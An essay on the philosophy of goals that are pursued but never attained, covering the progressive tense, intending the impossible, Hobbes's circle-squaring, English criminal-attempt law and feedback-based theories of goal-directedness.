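# Pursuing a goal without attaining it: whether an agent can have a goal it cannot reach

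## The difference between pursuing a goal and attaining it

A goal is the outcome that a system's behaviour is directed at, whether or not that outcome ever occurs. Many systems never attain their goals. An embryo develops normally for some weeks, then dies long before birth. A charity founded to end poverty closes after a century, when many people are still poor. A software agent, a program that carries out multi-step tasks with little supervision, has rewritten only half the files in a project when its user switches it off.

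We naturally describe each of these cases by a result that did not happen: the embryo was developing towards birth, the charity was trying to end poverty, and the agent was partway through rewriting the project, with half the files still unchanged. If these descriptions are true, something other than the result must make them true. Philosophers have long argued about what that is, and biologists and computer scientists now need an answer too.

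### Goal, pursuit, attainment and promotion

Pursuit is behaviour directed at a goal, whether or not it succeeds, and attainment is the goal coming about. Promotion is weaker than attainment and means doing something that favours a goal, on most accounts by making it more likely. Someone who buys a lottery ticket to get rich pursues wealth and promotes it very slightly, but very probably does not attain it. If the draw took place yesterday, buying the ticket is still pursuit, but on the usual account it promotes nothing. An agent can also promote a goal without pursuing it. A baker who opens at five in the morning for the trade may make the street safer, which the residents' association wants but the baker has never thought about.

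A goal can belong to a behaviour or to the organism performing it. Okasha (2022), in *Goal Attributions in Biology*, studies statements of the form "the goal of x is y", where x is usually a behaviour or process and sometimes an organism. An organism's goal can differ from the goal of what it is doing at the moment. A student whose goal is to pass her exams may be making toast, and the goal of the toast-making is breakfast. Not everything useful has a goal. A stag's antlers have a function, but Okasha remarks that it would be senseless to look for their goal, because antlers are not an activity or a process.

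Writers disagree about what can have a goal. Some use "goal" literally only where a mind represents the outcome and wants it, and they treat talk of a tadpole's goal as an analogy. Others apply the word to any suitably organised system. The marine biologist E. S. Russell (2018), in *Goal-Directed Activity in Life*, which dates from 1945, counts the healing of a wound and the regrowth of a severed nerve as goal-directed, though neither involves any foresight. In a current version of this wider view, *Sensorimotor teleology and goal-directedness*, Barandiaran and Rama ground an organism's goals in the way it maintains itself. Dung, in *Understanding Artificial Agency*, extends goals beyond living things, using a minimal sense in which bacteria and some chess programs have goals but tables and pocket calculators do not. The distinctions below hold on either usage, and readers who reserve goals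 for minds can take "the embryo's goal" as shorthand.

### Pursuing without attaining, and attaining without pursuing

English has different verbs for pursuing a goal and attaining it. In *The Concept of Mind* (1949), the philosopher Gilbert Ryle separated task verbs such as "hunt", "treat" and "travel" from achievement verbs such as "find", "heal" and "arrive". When we use an achievement verb, we assert that some state of affairs holds in addition to what the person did. A runner wins only if the rivals reach the tape later, and a doctor cures a patient only if the patient is well again. This is why someone can aim at a target in vain, whereas hitting it already implies success.

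Ryle also noticed that everyday speech blurs the line between pursuing and attaining. When success seems likely, people use the achievement verb before the goal has been attained. They describe a runner as winning from the start of a race that the runner goes on to lose, and a doctor may boast of curing a pneumonia that does not clear up. Similarly, a charity may announce in a leaflet that it "is ending poverty". Taken strictly, that is a claim about poverty, but the charity can vouch only for its own work.

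In *Physics*, Aristotle says that something is in vain when it is for the sake of a result and the result does not follow. A man who takes a walk to move his bowels has walked in vain if it does not help. If he takes a bath and no eclipse of the sun follows, the bath was not in vain on that account, since he did not take it to bring on an eclipse. So a failure requires that the missing outcome was what the action or process was for. An embryo that dies at seven weeks never becomes a violinist, but nobody would say its development failed to reach that outcome. A doctor who pours out the wrong dose still had a purpose, though it was "not attained", and Aristotle took malformed animals to be failures of the same kind in nature.

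People can also get something they were not pursuing at that moment. In Aristotle's example, a man who is collecting subscriptions for a feast goes somewhere on other business and happens to get his money there. He would have gone for that purpose had he known. Getting the money was a goal of his, but it was not the goal of that trip. In Russell's plainer case, a stone rolls downhill until it reaches the bottom. We need not suppose that the stone was pursuing anything, so strictly speaking it reaches an end state without attaining a goal.

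An agent can also pursue a goal and attain it without the pursuit bringing it about. Russell reports that a beetle struggling on its back stops struggling if someone gives it an object to cling to. Similarly, a rabbit that has lost blood normally makes new red cells in its bone marrow until the count is back to normal, but if an experimenter quickly replaces the blood by transfusion, the marrow produces no new ones. The count is normal again, but the rabbit's own processes did not restore it. A goal is therefore attained if it comes about, and whether the pursuit brought it about is a separate question. Luck may do so instead, as in Ryle's example of a random jolt that repairs a clock.

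### Five ways of falling short

A pursuit may stop midway. A cook turns off the gas under a half-made soup because the telephone rings with bad news. Neither the cook nor the recipe was at fault, and another half hour would have produced soup. Software agents are also commonly interrupted. According to The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else*, an account of a study by the AI company Anthropic, new users of Anthropic's coding agent interrupt it in about 5 per cent of work steps and experienced users in about 9 per cent, usually to correct it or to give it missing information. In 7 per cent of the interruptions, users had received enough help to carry on alone, so an agent can stop before finishing its task without the user having failed.

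An agent may also lack the ability to reach its goal. A man who has had three piano lessons may try to play a Chopin study and fail, even if nothing interrupts him. The extreme case is a person with locked-in syndrome, who can move only their eyes. Dung distinguishes having goals from what he calls efficacy, the power to affect the world without help from others, and concludes that people with this condition lack efficacy but are still agents with goals.

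In other cases, an obstacle in the surroundings keeps the agent from its goal. A commuter sets out for the office, for example, but a fallen tree has blocked the railway line. A salmon that leaps repeatedly at a waterfall on its way upstream, one of Russell's examples, is in the same position, though it has fewer alternatives.

An agent can also pursue an object that does not exist. A woman searches the attic for her grandfather's will, but he never wrote one. She may search skilfully, with all day to do it and nothing in her way. Okasha mentions a biological counterpart, a salmon swimming home to a stream that has dried up.

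Last, some goals are impossible for any agent to attain. A manager has five shifts to fill, with one person per shift, and tries to draw up a rota that gives each of three employees exactly two shifts. That would take six shifts, so no such rota is possible, but the manager may spend a whole evening trying to make one before noticing.

These cases differ in what it would have taken to attain the goal. The cook needed more time, the pianist needed more skill, and the commuter needed a clear line. The woman in the attic needed there to have been a will. No change would have let the manager succeed, except replacing the goal with a different one.

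The borders are not always sharp. A waterfall that defeats a weak salmon may not defeat a strong one, so whether the failure is due to the fish or the waterfall is partly a matter of taste. An embryo may die from a fault in its own chromosomes or from something that goes wrong around it. The charity is harder to place because its goal depends on what its founders meant by poverty. If they meant living below some fixed income, then wars, bad harvests and shortage of money are obstacles, and the goal could be attained in a richer, more peaceful world. If they meant belonging to the poorest tenth of the population, the charity is in the manager's position, since there will be a poorest tenth as long as incomes differ. The people handing out the food might do the same work under either definition.

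### Three separate questions

One can ask what makes it true that a system has a goal, how an observer could know that it has one, and whether the goal has to be attainable. People often use an answer to one of these questions to argue about another.

Okasha describes an exchange that shows how easily people confuse the first two. The biologist Ernst Mayr held that a process is goal-directed because an evolved program inside the organism guides it. The philosopher Ernest Nagel objected that we cannot observe any such program, so our judgements about goals must come from somewhere else. Okasha has doubts about Mayr's programs too, but finds this objection unconvincing because how we tell that something is an x is different from what makes it an x. For example, a jeweller can test for gold with a drop of acid, but the metal's reaction to acid isn't what makes it gold.

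Some theories are meant to bring the two questions close together. Dung, following the philosopher Daniel Dennett, holds that a system has a goal when attributing that goal to it is useful for predicting, understanding or controlling its behaviour. On Dung's view, the goal still does not depend on anyone attributing it, because the pattern in the behaviour is objective and can exist before anyone notices it.

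An observer has more trouble identifying an agent's goal when the agent fails to reach it. One of Russell's rules of thumb is that action stops when the goal is reached and usually continues when it is not. The end of the action is therefore a good clue to the goal, but only if the pursuit succeeds, because failed pursuits also end. A salmon leaps until it clears the fall or falls back exhausted, so an observer who knows only that it has stopped leaping can't tell which happened.

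We can ask people what they are trying to do, which we can't do with an embryo. Ryle pointed out that we expect people to be able to say, without research, what they have been engaged in, but not whether they have achieved it. Where asking is impractical, a record of what they said may do instead. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) used a classifier to read the transcripts of about 400,000 sessions with the company's coding agent and judge whether each person had succeeded, partly succeeded or failed in what they set out to do. A fourth label, "no clear goal", covered about 7.7 per cent of sessions. It is needed because nobody can mark a session as a failure without first settling what the person was trying to do. These labels concern the users' goals, not whether the agent had any of its own.

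A goal may be unattainable for a particular system as it stands, for any system in the present circumstances, or for anything in any circumstances. A theory could therefore readily allow the pianist's goal but not the manager's.

A related dispute is whether it is ever rational to pursue the impossible. Agassi (1981), in *On pursuing the unattainable*, criticises the view that it never is, but denies that all impossible aims are reasonable. Cíntora (2006), in *Are Impossible Goals Rational?*, argues against the philosopher of science Larry Laudan that a valuable but impossible goal can be rational if one can approach it without any known limit. Both are writing about which goals are sensible to have. Anyone who calls a person's goal irrational because nobody could reach it has already granted that the person has it. A sceptic might answer that the person's real goal is something more modest,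 such as getting closer. That is plausible for the charity, since halving poverty would be well worth achieving, but much less plausible for the manager, who wants that rota and has no use for one that only comes close.

### What depends on the answer

Failed pursuits limit how goals can explain behaviour. If a salmon leaps because its goal is to get upstream, but it never gets there, its arrival cannot have caused the leaping. Even when a salmon does arrive, the arrival comes too late to have caused the leaping, though here it is easier to think that it did. The explanation must therefore rely on something true of the fish while it is leaping, whether or not it gets upstream.

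Prediction depends on the same facts. Faced with the fallen tree, the commuter will go to the bus stop if her goal is to reach the office, but she will go home if she only wanted a ride on the train. Similarly, someone who knows what the interrupted software agent was trying to do can predict which files it will change next if the user switches it back on. They may not be able to work this out from the finished half of the work alone.

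When two agents produce the same result, their responsibility often depends on what each was pursuing. We judge a lifeguard who swims out but reaches a drowning man too late differently from one who watches from the beach, even though the man drowns in both cases. Similarly, a charity that spent its money fighting poverty for a century and one that spent it on its own offices might leave the same number of people poor, but donors would still want to know which of the two they had been paying for.

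## Interrupted action, and trying or intending the impossible

If a truck hits Mary when she is halfway over the road, "Mary was crossing the street" is true and "Mary crossed the street" is false. Linguists call the verb form in "was crossing" the progressive. With some verbs, whenever the progressive is true, the simple past is true too. If Mary was pushing a cart, then she pushed a cart, however soon she stopped. This doesn't hold for verbs with a built-in end point, such as crossing a street or drawing a circle. Aristotle noticed the difference in the *Metaphysics*, where he remarks that a person who is seeing has already seen, but a person who is learning has not yet learnt. The puzzle is how we can truly describe an action by an ending it never reached. The linguist David Dowty named this the imperfective paradox, though Zucchi (2021), in *Progressive*, points out that it is not really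 a paradox because it has no absurd conclusion.

Michael Bennett and Barbara Partee proposed early on that Mary is crossing the street at a given moment if that moment falls within a longer stretch of time over which she crosses it. Landman (1992), in *The Progressive*, objects that if a truck hits her partway across, no such stretch exists, so the proposal wrongly implies that she was never crossing.

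Dowty's remedy was to look beyond what actually happened to other possible worlds, which are complete ways that things might go. He considered the worlds that match ours up to the moment in question and then take their normal course, which he called inertia worlds. On his account, Mary is crossing the street if she gets across in every inertia world. Even if lightning strikes her halfway, she was crossing before it struck, because lightning is not part of the normal course of events.

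The truck example is harder for Dowty to explain. When the truck is a second away and nobody has noticed it, a collision is the normal course of events, so he has to say that Mary was not crossing the street at that moment, which is plainly wrong. His account also fails when there is a miracle. In Landman's example, Mary is a poor swimmer who sets off from France to swim across the Atlantic. If she sinks after an hour, she was not crossing the Atlantic. But if God carries her over, someone who later watches a film of her first half hour could truthfully say that she was, unbelievably, crossing the Atlantic. In both versions, she drowns in the normal continuation of that half hour.

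Landman follows the action instead of asking what would normally happen to the whole world. We follow what Mary is doing in the real world until it stops. If it stops before it is complete, we move to the nearest possible world where that obstacle did not stop it and follow it there. We can repeat this, removing one obstacle at a time, but only while the action had a reasonable chance of getting that far, judged by what is internal to it. A second truck behind the first makes no difference, because an ordinary walker has a good chance of crossing a road. The swimmer gets a few more strokes, and perhaps a few more after that, but the reasonable worlds run out long before the swimmer reaches America.

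Landman needs the condition about reasonable chances to handle an example from Igal Kvart. Mary, who is moderately strong, attacks the Roman army alone and kills a couple of soldiers before one of them kills her. She was clearly not wiping out the Roman army. But if the only test were whether she would have finished had there been no danger of interruption, she would pass, because the danger comes from the soldiers, and a world without them has no Roman army. Under Landman's procedure, we remove the soldier who killed her, then the next one, and stop long before the last.

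It isn't obvious how to tell what is internal to an action. Landman counts the balance of strength between Mary and the Romans as internal to the fight, but he treats the truck as external to the crossing. Presumably this is because wiping out the Roman army involves the Romans in a way that crossing a street doesn't involve traffic. If so, the verdict depends partly on how we describe what she is doing. Paul Portner's rival account, which Zucchi also reviews, makes this dependence explicit. The same walk can be both a crossing and a walk into a collision, because different facts are relevant under each description.

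### When completion was never possible

Sometimes the ending was out of reach from the start. For Dowty, an obstacle already in place makes the progressive false, so a commuter whose railway line is blocked by a fallen tree was not travelling to the office, even before she heard about the tree. For Landman she was, because the tree is external to her journey. But on Landman's view, a man who has had three piano lessons was not playing the Chopin study, if playing it means getting to the end, because he lacked the skill.

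Dowty and Landman agree that nobody can be in the process of doing something strictly impossible. On their accounts, the manager spent an evening on the shift rota but was never drawing it up, because no possible world contains that rota. "John is squaring the circle" is false on such accounts for the same reason, and Zucchi thinks this is the right result.

The philosopher Zoltán Gendler Szabó objected to the principle behind these verdicts, which he stated as "nothing is happening unless it can eventually happen". Zucchi reports three of his counterexamples. George has incurable heart disease and is in hospital with a gunshot wound. He is dying from the gunshot and the heart disease, though he cannot die from both. Antoni, an architect, is building a cathedral that he cannot finish in his lifetime. Frank, a nine-year-old, has decided to enumerate the primes and has begun with 2, 3 and 5.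 Szabó thinks Frank is enumerating the primes, even though there are infinitely many and nobody could finish.

The first two examples have answers. We can read the sentence about George as two claims, that he is dying from a gunshot and that he is dying from heart disease, and each death is possible. Antoni has colleagues and successors, and together they can finish the cathedral. If he were working alone, it would be much less natural to say that he was building it.

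Frank is the important case because he could not finish even with unlimited help. Zucchi suggests replying that Frank is not really enumerating the primes, only trying to. That sounds slightly off, since he is getting every one of them right. Perhaps "enumerating the primes" is more like "walking" than like "crossing the street", so that doing some of it counts as having done it. If so, his case does not show whether someone can be in the middle of a task that is impossible to finish.

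Szabó thought the examples were inconclusive, but he took them as a reason to look for an account on which the progressive describes only what is actually there. Terence Parsons had already offered one, on which a crossing can "hold" at a time, meaning that it is in progress, without ever "culminating". This account allows an impossible project to be in progress. As Landman argues, however, it does not explain the difference between the two swimmers. Their first half hours are exactly alike, and Parsons can only say that a crossing of the Atlantic held in one case and not in the other.

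More recently, Nadathur and Bar-Asher Siegal (2023), in *Modeling progress*, replaced possible continuations with a causal model, partly because speakers accept progressives about unlikely or out-of-reach events. For each type of event, the model lists sets of conditions that would together be sufficient for its completion, along with conditions that would rule it out. The model therefore allows progressives about unlikely events, but presumably not about squaring the circle, since no set of conditions is sufficient for that.

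### The argument against impossible intentions

"Mary was trying to wipe out the Roman army" may well be true even though she was not wiping it out. So someone who accepts Landman's verdict can still say that she had that goal, as long as trying doesn't require a real chance of success. Many philosophers have doubted that people can intend what they believe to be impossible, roughly for the following reason.

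1. Someone who intends to do a thing believes that they will do it.
2. Someone who believes that a thing is impossible believes that they will not do it.
3. Nobody can believe, with both thoughts in view, that they will do a thing and that they will not.
4. So nobody can knowingly intend to do what they believe to be impossible.

Most of the dispute is about the first premise. The philosopher Paul Grice supported it by pointing out that it is odd to say "I intend to go to the concert, but I may not go." Bratman (1984), in *Two Faces of Intention*, argues against it with an example in which he plans to stop at a bookstore on the way home, knowing that he tends to go into "automatic pilot" on his bicycle. He doesn't believe that he will stop, because he may well forget, but he still plans to.

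Alfred Mele's weaker premise, that people who intend something do not believe they will probably fail, allows for the absent-minded cyclist in the bookstore example but still rules out intending what one believes impossible. The bookstore example therefore does not show that such intentions can exist. Defending them requires an example of someone who intends to do something they believe is impossible.

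In *Impossible Intentions*, Buckwalter, Rose and Turri collect several possible examples of someone intending what they believe they will not achieve. Irving Thalberg described a lifeguard who works to resuscitate a swimmer while strongly but wrongly believing that the swimmer has drowned. In Kirk Ludwig's example, a man whose car is blocking in an angry neighbour tries to start it to pacify the neighbour, though he believes the battery is dead. Elizabeth Anscombe wrote of a person who is certain of breaking down under torture but is determined not to.

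Ludwig's driver is the easiest of these to explain away. He wants the neighbour to see him turn the key, and he can achieve that without intending the engine to start. The lifeguard is a more convincing case, because if the swimmer coughed, the lifeguard would have achieved exactly what he was working for. A sceptic can still say that the lifeguard intends only to do what would revive a swimmer who could be revived, or that he still has some hope despite claiming to be certain.

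Buckwalter and his colleagues put cases like these to members of the public. In their first experiment, 540 people read about someone who says either "It's impossible but I will" or "It's possible and I will" do a certain thing. They rated whether the person intended to do it on a scale from 1 to 7, and the average was 5.25 when the person thought it impossible and 6.32 when the person thought it possible. The second experiment used a story about a physicist called Sabrina, who believes that a mathematical proof is impossible to solve and announces that she will solve it. When the choice was between "does intend" and "does not intend", 62 of 66 readers said that she did intend to solve it. When the alternative was that she "is only telling herself she intends" to, only 32 of 69 said that she did. In a third experiment, the story added that Sabrina cancelled all her other work to concentrate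 on the proof, and the number who said she intended to solve it rose to 49 of 60.

These results show that most people are willing to use the word "intends" in such cases, especially when the person acts toward the goal. They don't settle the argument, because readers may never fully accept that an outcome is impossible, as Buckwalter and colleagues acknowledge. The character in every story also flatly announces success, and some readers may have believed the character.

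Fred Adams went further and denied that one can even try to do what one believes impossible. He asked what would make such behaviour an attempt at one thing rather than another. If belief places no limit on trying, it seems that a philosopher could try to fly across the Atlantic by typing out an abstract. *Trying the Impossible* (Ludwig, 1995) defends the opposite view against Adams. The lifeguard example suggests one way to answer his question. Chest compressions are a recognised method of reviving people, and the lifeguard adjusts them to the state of the swimmer, whereas the typist isn't using a method of flying or adjusting the typing to the crossing. Adams is right, though, that something must make the behaviour an attempt at that particular goal.

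### Bratman's two video games

Bratman has a different reason for separating trying from intending, which doesn't depend on anyone believing that a single goal is impossible. He argues against the Simple View, according to which a person who does something intentionally must have intended to do it. In his example, someone plays a video game in which she guides a missile towards a target. The game is hard and she doubts that she will succeed, but she is skilful and hits the target intentionally. In a second case, she is ambidextrous and plays on two machines at once, one with each hand. She hits target 1 and misses target 2. She has still hit target 1 intentionally, and she was trying just as hard to hit target 2.

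In the last version, the player knows that she cannot hit both targets, because the machines shut down if she is about to hit both at the same moment. Hitting either one earns a reward, so she again plays both. This is sensible if hits are rare. Suppose she has one chance in ten of hitting the target on each machine, independently of the other. She would then win about 10 times in 100 by playing one machine and about 18 times in 100 by playing both, even though the machines would shut down about once.

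Suppose she hits target 1 by skill and in just the way she was trying to. Then she hits it intentionally, so on the Simple View she intends to hit it. But she treats the two targets alike, so she must also intend to hit target 2. She would then have two intentions that she knows cannot both succeed, which Bratman regards as irrational. But what she does is not irrational. He concludes that she intends to hit neither target, though she is trying to hit each of them, and that the Simple View is false.

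The argument depends on Bratman's view that we use intentions to coordinate what we do over time and with other people. Our intentions should therefore fit together into a plan that we could carry out in full if our beliefs are true. A person may want to play basketball and finish a paper today, knowing that there isn't time for both. Intending both would be a mistake, because their other plans for the day would depend on something that could not happen. Aiming at a target doesn't have to meet this standard, because it requires only that the target guides the player's movements and that she will stop when she sees that she has hit it.

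Bratman considers the objection that she was only trying to hit one target or the other. He replies that this describes a different case, such as firing a single shot at two targets standing close together. In his case, she follows each target with a different hand.

Other philosophers keep the link between trying and intending but give up the ban on inconsistent intentions. For them, having a goal that one is settled on pursuing is the same as intending it, so the player rationally intends to hit each target. Núñez (2020), in *An alternative norm of intention consistency*, offers them a narrower rule, on which it is irrational to intend two ends if you believe that intending one would itself prevent the other. If target 1 were so easy that the player was sure to hit it once she decided to, deciding to hit it would amount to deciding not to hit target 2. In Bratman's case she has no such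 confidence, and she can leave it to circumstances which target she hits, if any. Núñez does not say which rule is correct.

On either view, each target is a goal of hers, although she knows that she can't attain both. Each target is attainable on its own, so the games don't show that anyone can pursue a goal that is impossible in itself, only that an argument against intending the impossible need not be an argument against having it as a goal. One could agree with Mele that the lifeguard does not intend to revive the swimmer and still say that the compressions are aimed at reviving the swimmer.

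### Hobbes and the circle

Unlike the lifeguard, who thought a possible task was impossible, Thomas Hobbes thought he could do an impossible one. In *De Corpore* (1655) he published what he believed were ways of squaring the circle, which means constructing a square with exactly the same area as a given circle, using only a straightedge and compass. The Oxford mathematician John Wallis exposed the errors, but Hobbes replied with new constructions and kept publishing them into his eighties.

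Ferdinand von Lindemann proved in 1882 that the task is impossible. A circle of radius 1 has an area of π, so a square of equal area must have sides of length √π. Starting from a length of 1, a straightedge and compass can produce only lengths obtained by adding, subtracting, multiplying, dividing and taking square roots. Every such length solves some polynomial equation with whole-number coefficients. Lindemann showed that π solves no such equation. Neither does √π, because if it did, its square, π, would also solve one.

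So nothing Hobbes could have done would have worked, and on Dowty's and Landman's accounts he was never squaring the circle. But he was certainly trying to. He wanted an exact construction, and good approximations had been available since Archimedes, so it would be a stretch to say that his real goal was to get close. The argument against impossible intentions doesn't apply to him either, because he believed he would succeed, and more than once he believed he had.

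Hobbes's case is a problem for the view that a person's goal is the set of possible worlds in which it comes about. That set is empty both for squaring the circle and for the manager's rota, so the view treats them as the same goal. They are different goals, since Hobbes drew arcs and tangents and would have been indifferent to a list of shifts. To tell them apart, we need to know what Hobbes and the manager each took success to be, or what steps they thought would lead to it.

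Someone who understands and accepts Lindemann's proof is in a different situation. They know that no line they draw is a better step towards the square than any other, whereas the lifeguard could at least use a method that works on other swimmers. If they carried on drawing, we would look for another explanation, perhaps that they were showing a class where the usual constructions fail. Adams's challenge is hardest to answer here, and it is doubtful whether anything could count as trying to square the circle with the proof fully in mind. An amateur who has heard of the proof but thinks it mistaken is in the same position as Hobbes.

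### Impossible attempts in law

English criminal law has had to decide whether people like Hobbes, who pursue the impossible while believing it possible, are guilty of an attempt. In *Haughton v Smith* (1973), police had intercepted a van carrying stolen corned beef and let it continue with officers inside, to catch the people waiting for it. Smith met the van and helped to arrange the disposal of the load. The prosecution accepted that by then the goods were back in lawful custody and so were no longer stolen in law. The House of Lords held that Smith was not guilty of attempting to handle stolen goods. He would not have committed the offence even if he had done everything he set out to do with that corned beef, and the Lords did not think steps towards an innocent result could be a criminal attempt. By the same reasoning, a thief who put his hand into an empty pocket was not guilty of attempted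 theft.

Parliament reversed this in the Criminal Attempts Act 1981. Under the Act, a person who intends to commit an offence is guilty of attempting it if they do something more than merely preparatory to committing it, even if the facts make the offence impossible. Courts must judge the person's intention as if the facts had been as the person believed them to be.

The Lords were slow to accept the change. In *Anderton v Ryan* (1985), a woman had bought a cheap video recorder that she believed to be stolen, but the prosecution could not prove that it was. The Lords acquitted her of attempted handling, on the ground that what she had actually done was innocent. A year later they overruled themselves in *R v Shivpuri*. Shivpuri had agreed to receive and pass on packages that he thought contained heroin or cannabis. Analysis showed that they contained snuff or similar harmless vegetable matter.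 The Lords upheld his conviction for attempting to deal with a prohibited drug. Lord Bridge, who had been in the majority in *Anderton v Ryan*, gave the leading speech and admitted that the earlier decision was wrong.

The Act's test depends on what the defendant believed, so it covers people who think they can succeed. Someone who knows a packet contains snuff does not attempt to deal in heroin by delivering it. The Act also does not create new offences for people who are mistaken about the law. A traveller who smuggles in banknotes, wrongly believing it is a crime to import them, has not attempted a crime.

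The law can hold someone guilty of attempting a crime even when the fact that would make the act criminal is no part of their goal. Shivpuri's job was to deliver drugs, and he never had any. But the woman in *Anderton v Ryan* wanted a cheap video recorder and got one. She would presumably have been just as happy, or happier, to learn that it wasn't stolen. After *Shivpuri* she too would be guilty of an attempt, because she believed she was buying stolen goods.

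## Goals defined by behaviour, and the problem of failure

A court could establish what Shivpuri was attempting because he had beliefs about the packages. Thermostats and homing torpedoes have no beliefs, yet it seems natural to say that a thermostat is keeping a room warm or that a torpedo is chasing a ship. In the mid-twentieth century, several writers tried to explain what makes such descriptions true by looking only at how a system behaves. They wanted one explanation for machines, animals and people, without words such as "purpose" and "intention", since explaining goals by intentions leaves intentions unexplained.

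### Machines that correct their errors

An early version appeared in a short essay by the physiologist Arturo Rosenblueth, the mathematician Norbert Wiener and the engineer Julian Bigelow. During the Second World War, Wiener and Bigelow tried to build a device to predict where an enemy aircraft would be when a shell reached it. According to Pickering, in *The Birth of Cybernetics*, the essay grew out of this work and became central to cybernetics, a new field concerned with complex systems.

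Rosenblueth, Wiener and Bigelow (1943), in *Behavior, Purpose and Teleology*, call behaviour purposeful if we may interpret it as directed at a final condition in which the system stands in a definite relation to another object or event. Many useful machines don't qualify. A clock runs in an orderly way but isn't moving towards a final condition, and a gun fires just as well at nothing in particular. A torpedo with a target-seeking mechanism does qualify, and they regard its purpose as part of the torpedo itself.

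The torpedo works by negative feedback, which means that the remaining error controls what it does next. If the ship is to the left, the torpedo turns left, which reduces the error. Rosenblueth and his colleagues concluded that a system can attain a goal only if it receives "signals from the goal" at some time, though not necessarily throughout. For example, a snake strikes at a frog too quickly to correct the movement by sight, so it must rely on what it saw beforehand.

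### Plasticity, persistence and Nagel's definition

The philosophers Richard Braithwaite (1953) and Ernest Nagel (1961) emphasised the pattern of behaviour more than the mechanism behind it. On their theory, a system is plastic with respect to an outcome if it reaches that outcome from different starting points or by different routes. It is persistent if it compensates for disturbances, within some range, to stay on course for the outcome. A falcon is plastic with respect to catching prey because it can start from almost anywhere in a field, and persistent because it changes direction when the prey does. An observer can test for both properties by moving the system or getting in its way, without knowing how it works inside.

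Nagel made this more exact. The philosopher Matthew Tugby sets out Nagel's definition in general terms in *Teleology*. A house with a boiler and a thermostat illustrates it.

We first choose a system, its environment and a state the system can be in, which Nagel calls G. Here the system is the house, the environment is the weather, and G is an indoor temperature within one degree of 20°C. G has to be distinctive of the system, not a state it merely happens to be in.

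Next we list the parts of the system that affect whether it is in G, and give each a variable. One variable is the boiler's average output, say 2,000 watts. Another is how fast the house leaks heat, say 200 watts for every degree it is warmer than the air outside. The environment can have a variable too, here the outside temperature, say 10°C. At 20°C, the house then loses as much heat as the boiler supplies, so it stays in G.

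Now someone opens a window, and the leak rises to 250 watts per degree. If the boiler's output stayed the same, the house would cool to 18°C and leave G. But the thermostat keeps the boiler on for longer, so the average output rises to 2,500 watts and the temperature returns to 20°C. Nagel uses "primary variation" for a change that would take the system out of G if the other variables kept their values. A system is "directively organized" towards G if its parts compensate for primary variations so that it stays in G or at least tends towards it. We can add that it must compensate for changes in the environment, such as a cold night.

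On this definition, goal-directedness comes in degrees. If the boiler can supply at most 6,000 watts, it can keep the house at 20°C with the window shut until the temperature outside falls to −10°C. A 4,000-watt boiler could do so only down to 0°C. The house with the larger boiler can stay at 20°C under a wider range of disturbances, so it is more strongly goal-directed. As a minimum, Braithwaite required only that a system could reach its goal in more than one set of conditions. Nagel suspected that there might be no clear cut-off.

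The definition includes only causes and effects. For Nagel, someone who says the house is trying to stay at 20°C is describing the same facts as someone who describes the boiler and its switch, but with a different emphasis.

One objection is that the definition is too broad. A ball at the bottom of a bowl rolls back to the bottom whichever way we push it, but few people would say that it has a goal. Nagel replied that the variables in a goal-directed system must be independent of one another. If we disconnect the thermostat, the boiler can have any output at any position of the window. The force that pushes the ball back isn't independent of the ball's position, because the laws of motion link the two. Other writers excluded the ball by requiring negative feedback. Tugby wonders whether either restriction is necessary, since a theory that allows degrees could count the ball as goal-directed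 to a very low degree.

### When the goal never comes about

A more serious objection, the problem of failure, is that the theory relies on success. On a −20°C night, the 6,000-watt boiler runs without a break and the house still settles at only 10°C. Nagel can deal with this failure, because the same house returns to 20°C in milder weather. But some systems fail every time, and the philosopher Lowell Nissen complained that theories of "trial and success" cannot account for them.

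Rosenblueth and colleagues described such a system themselves. A machine following a moving light turns too far and ends up pointing even further off course on the other side. It then turns back harder and overshoots by more, and the swings grow until it misses the light altogether. They compared it with a patient with a damaged cerebellum, a part of the brain that helps control movement. When the patient is asked to lift a glass of water to his mouth, his hand swings more and more widely as it gets closer, and the water spills.

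We know what the machine and the patient failed to do only because a designer built the machine to hit the light and someone asked the patient to lift the glass. We could not easily have worked this out from their swings. In later work, Rosenblueth and Wiener denied that the designer decides a machine's goal, because a weapon might be organised to kill people its designer never meant to harm. They therefore need something in the machine itself that makes hitting the light its goal, even if it never hits a light.

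The philosopher Richard Taylor pointed out in 1950 that the object of a pursuit may not exist. A woman might search the attic for a will that her grandfather never wrote. She cannot receive signals from the will, and there cannot be several routes to it, as plasticity requires. If having a goal required either of these, she would not be looking for the will, which is absurd.

Braithwaite could have dealt with such cases by dropping the requirement that the behaviour ever reach its goal. Israel Scheffler, another philosopher, found that this change led to what he called the difficulty of multiple goals. In his example, a cat crouches in front of a mousehole but no mouse comes out. We would say that the cat is trying to catch a mouse. But if the behaviour no longer has to end in its goal, the crouching fits many other goals equally well. The cat might be trying to catch a bird, or waiting for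 a bowl of cream. In Tugby's example, his baby son cries at night while both parents are too deeply asleep to hear. The crying might have been for milk, play or a cuddle.

For a theory that identifies goals with patterns of behaviour, this problem concerns what makes it true that the cat has one goal and not another, as well as what evidence an observer has. If the whole pattern fits more than one goal, no further fact determines which one the cat has, so more observation would not solve the problem.

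The cat's earlier hunts may help a little. If it has often crouched at this hole and then caught a mouse, we can reasonably assume it is after a mouse tonight. But a kitten on its first hunt has no past hunts to go by. The adult cat has presumably crouched in front of birds as well, so we would need to know which of its past hunts tonight's crouching resembles in the relevant way.

### What the cat would have done

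Andrew Woodfield, among others, saw an obvious repair, which is to ask what the cat would have done if a mouse had appeared. A statement about what would happen in different circumstances is called a counterfactual. Tugby (2024), in *The property of goal-directedness*, formulates the proposal roughly as follows: the cat's crouching is directed at catching a mouse if and only if, had a mouse come out of the hole, the cat would have caught it, adjusting its movements as necessary. Nagel himself sometimes wrote this way, saying that if the blood had contained more or less water, the kidneys would have changed their activity accordingly.

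Tugby noticed that philosophers had tried to explain dispositions in the same way. A disposition is a property, such as fragility, that a thing can have without ever showing it. A glass that never breaks may still be fragile, and a natural explanation is that it would break if someone struck it. Critics have found three kinds of counterexample to this explanation, and Tugby argues that for each there is a similar counterexample for goals.

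A goal may disappear just when the agent could attain it. Suppose the cat's owner is standing by with some fresh salmon and would offer it as soon as a mouse appeared. The cat would then lose interest in the mouse and would not catch it, although catching a mouse had been its goal until then. In another of Scheffler's examples, a dog trapped in a cave paws at the door to get out. Tugby adds that it may be freezing outside, so that the dog would change its mind as soon as the door opened. C. B. Martin devised the corresponding case for dispositions, in which a device cuts off the power to a live wire the instant anything touches it, so that no current would flow if we touched the wire, even though it is live.

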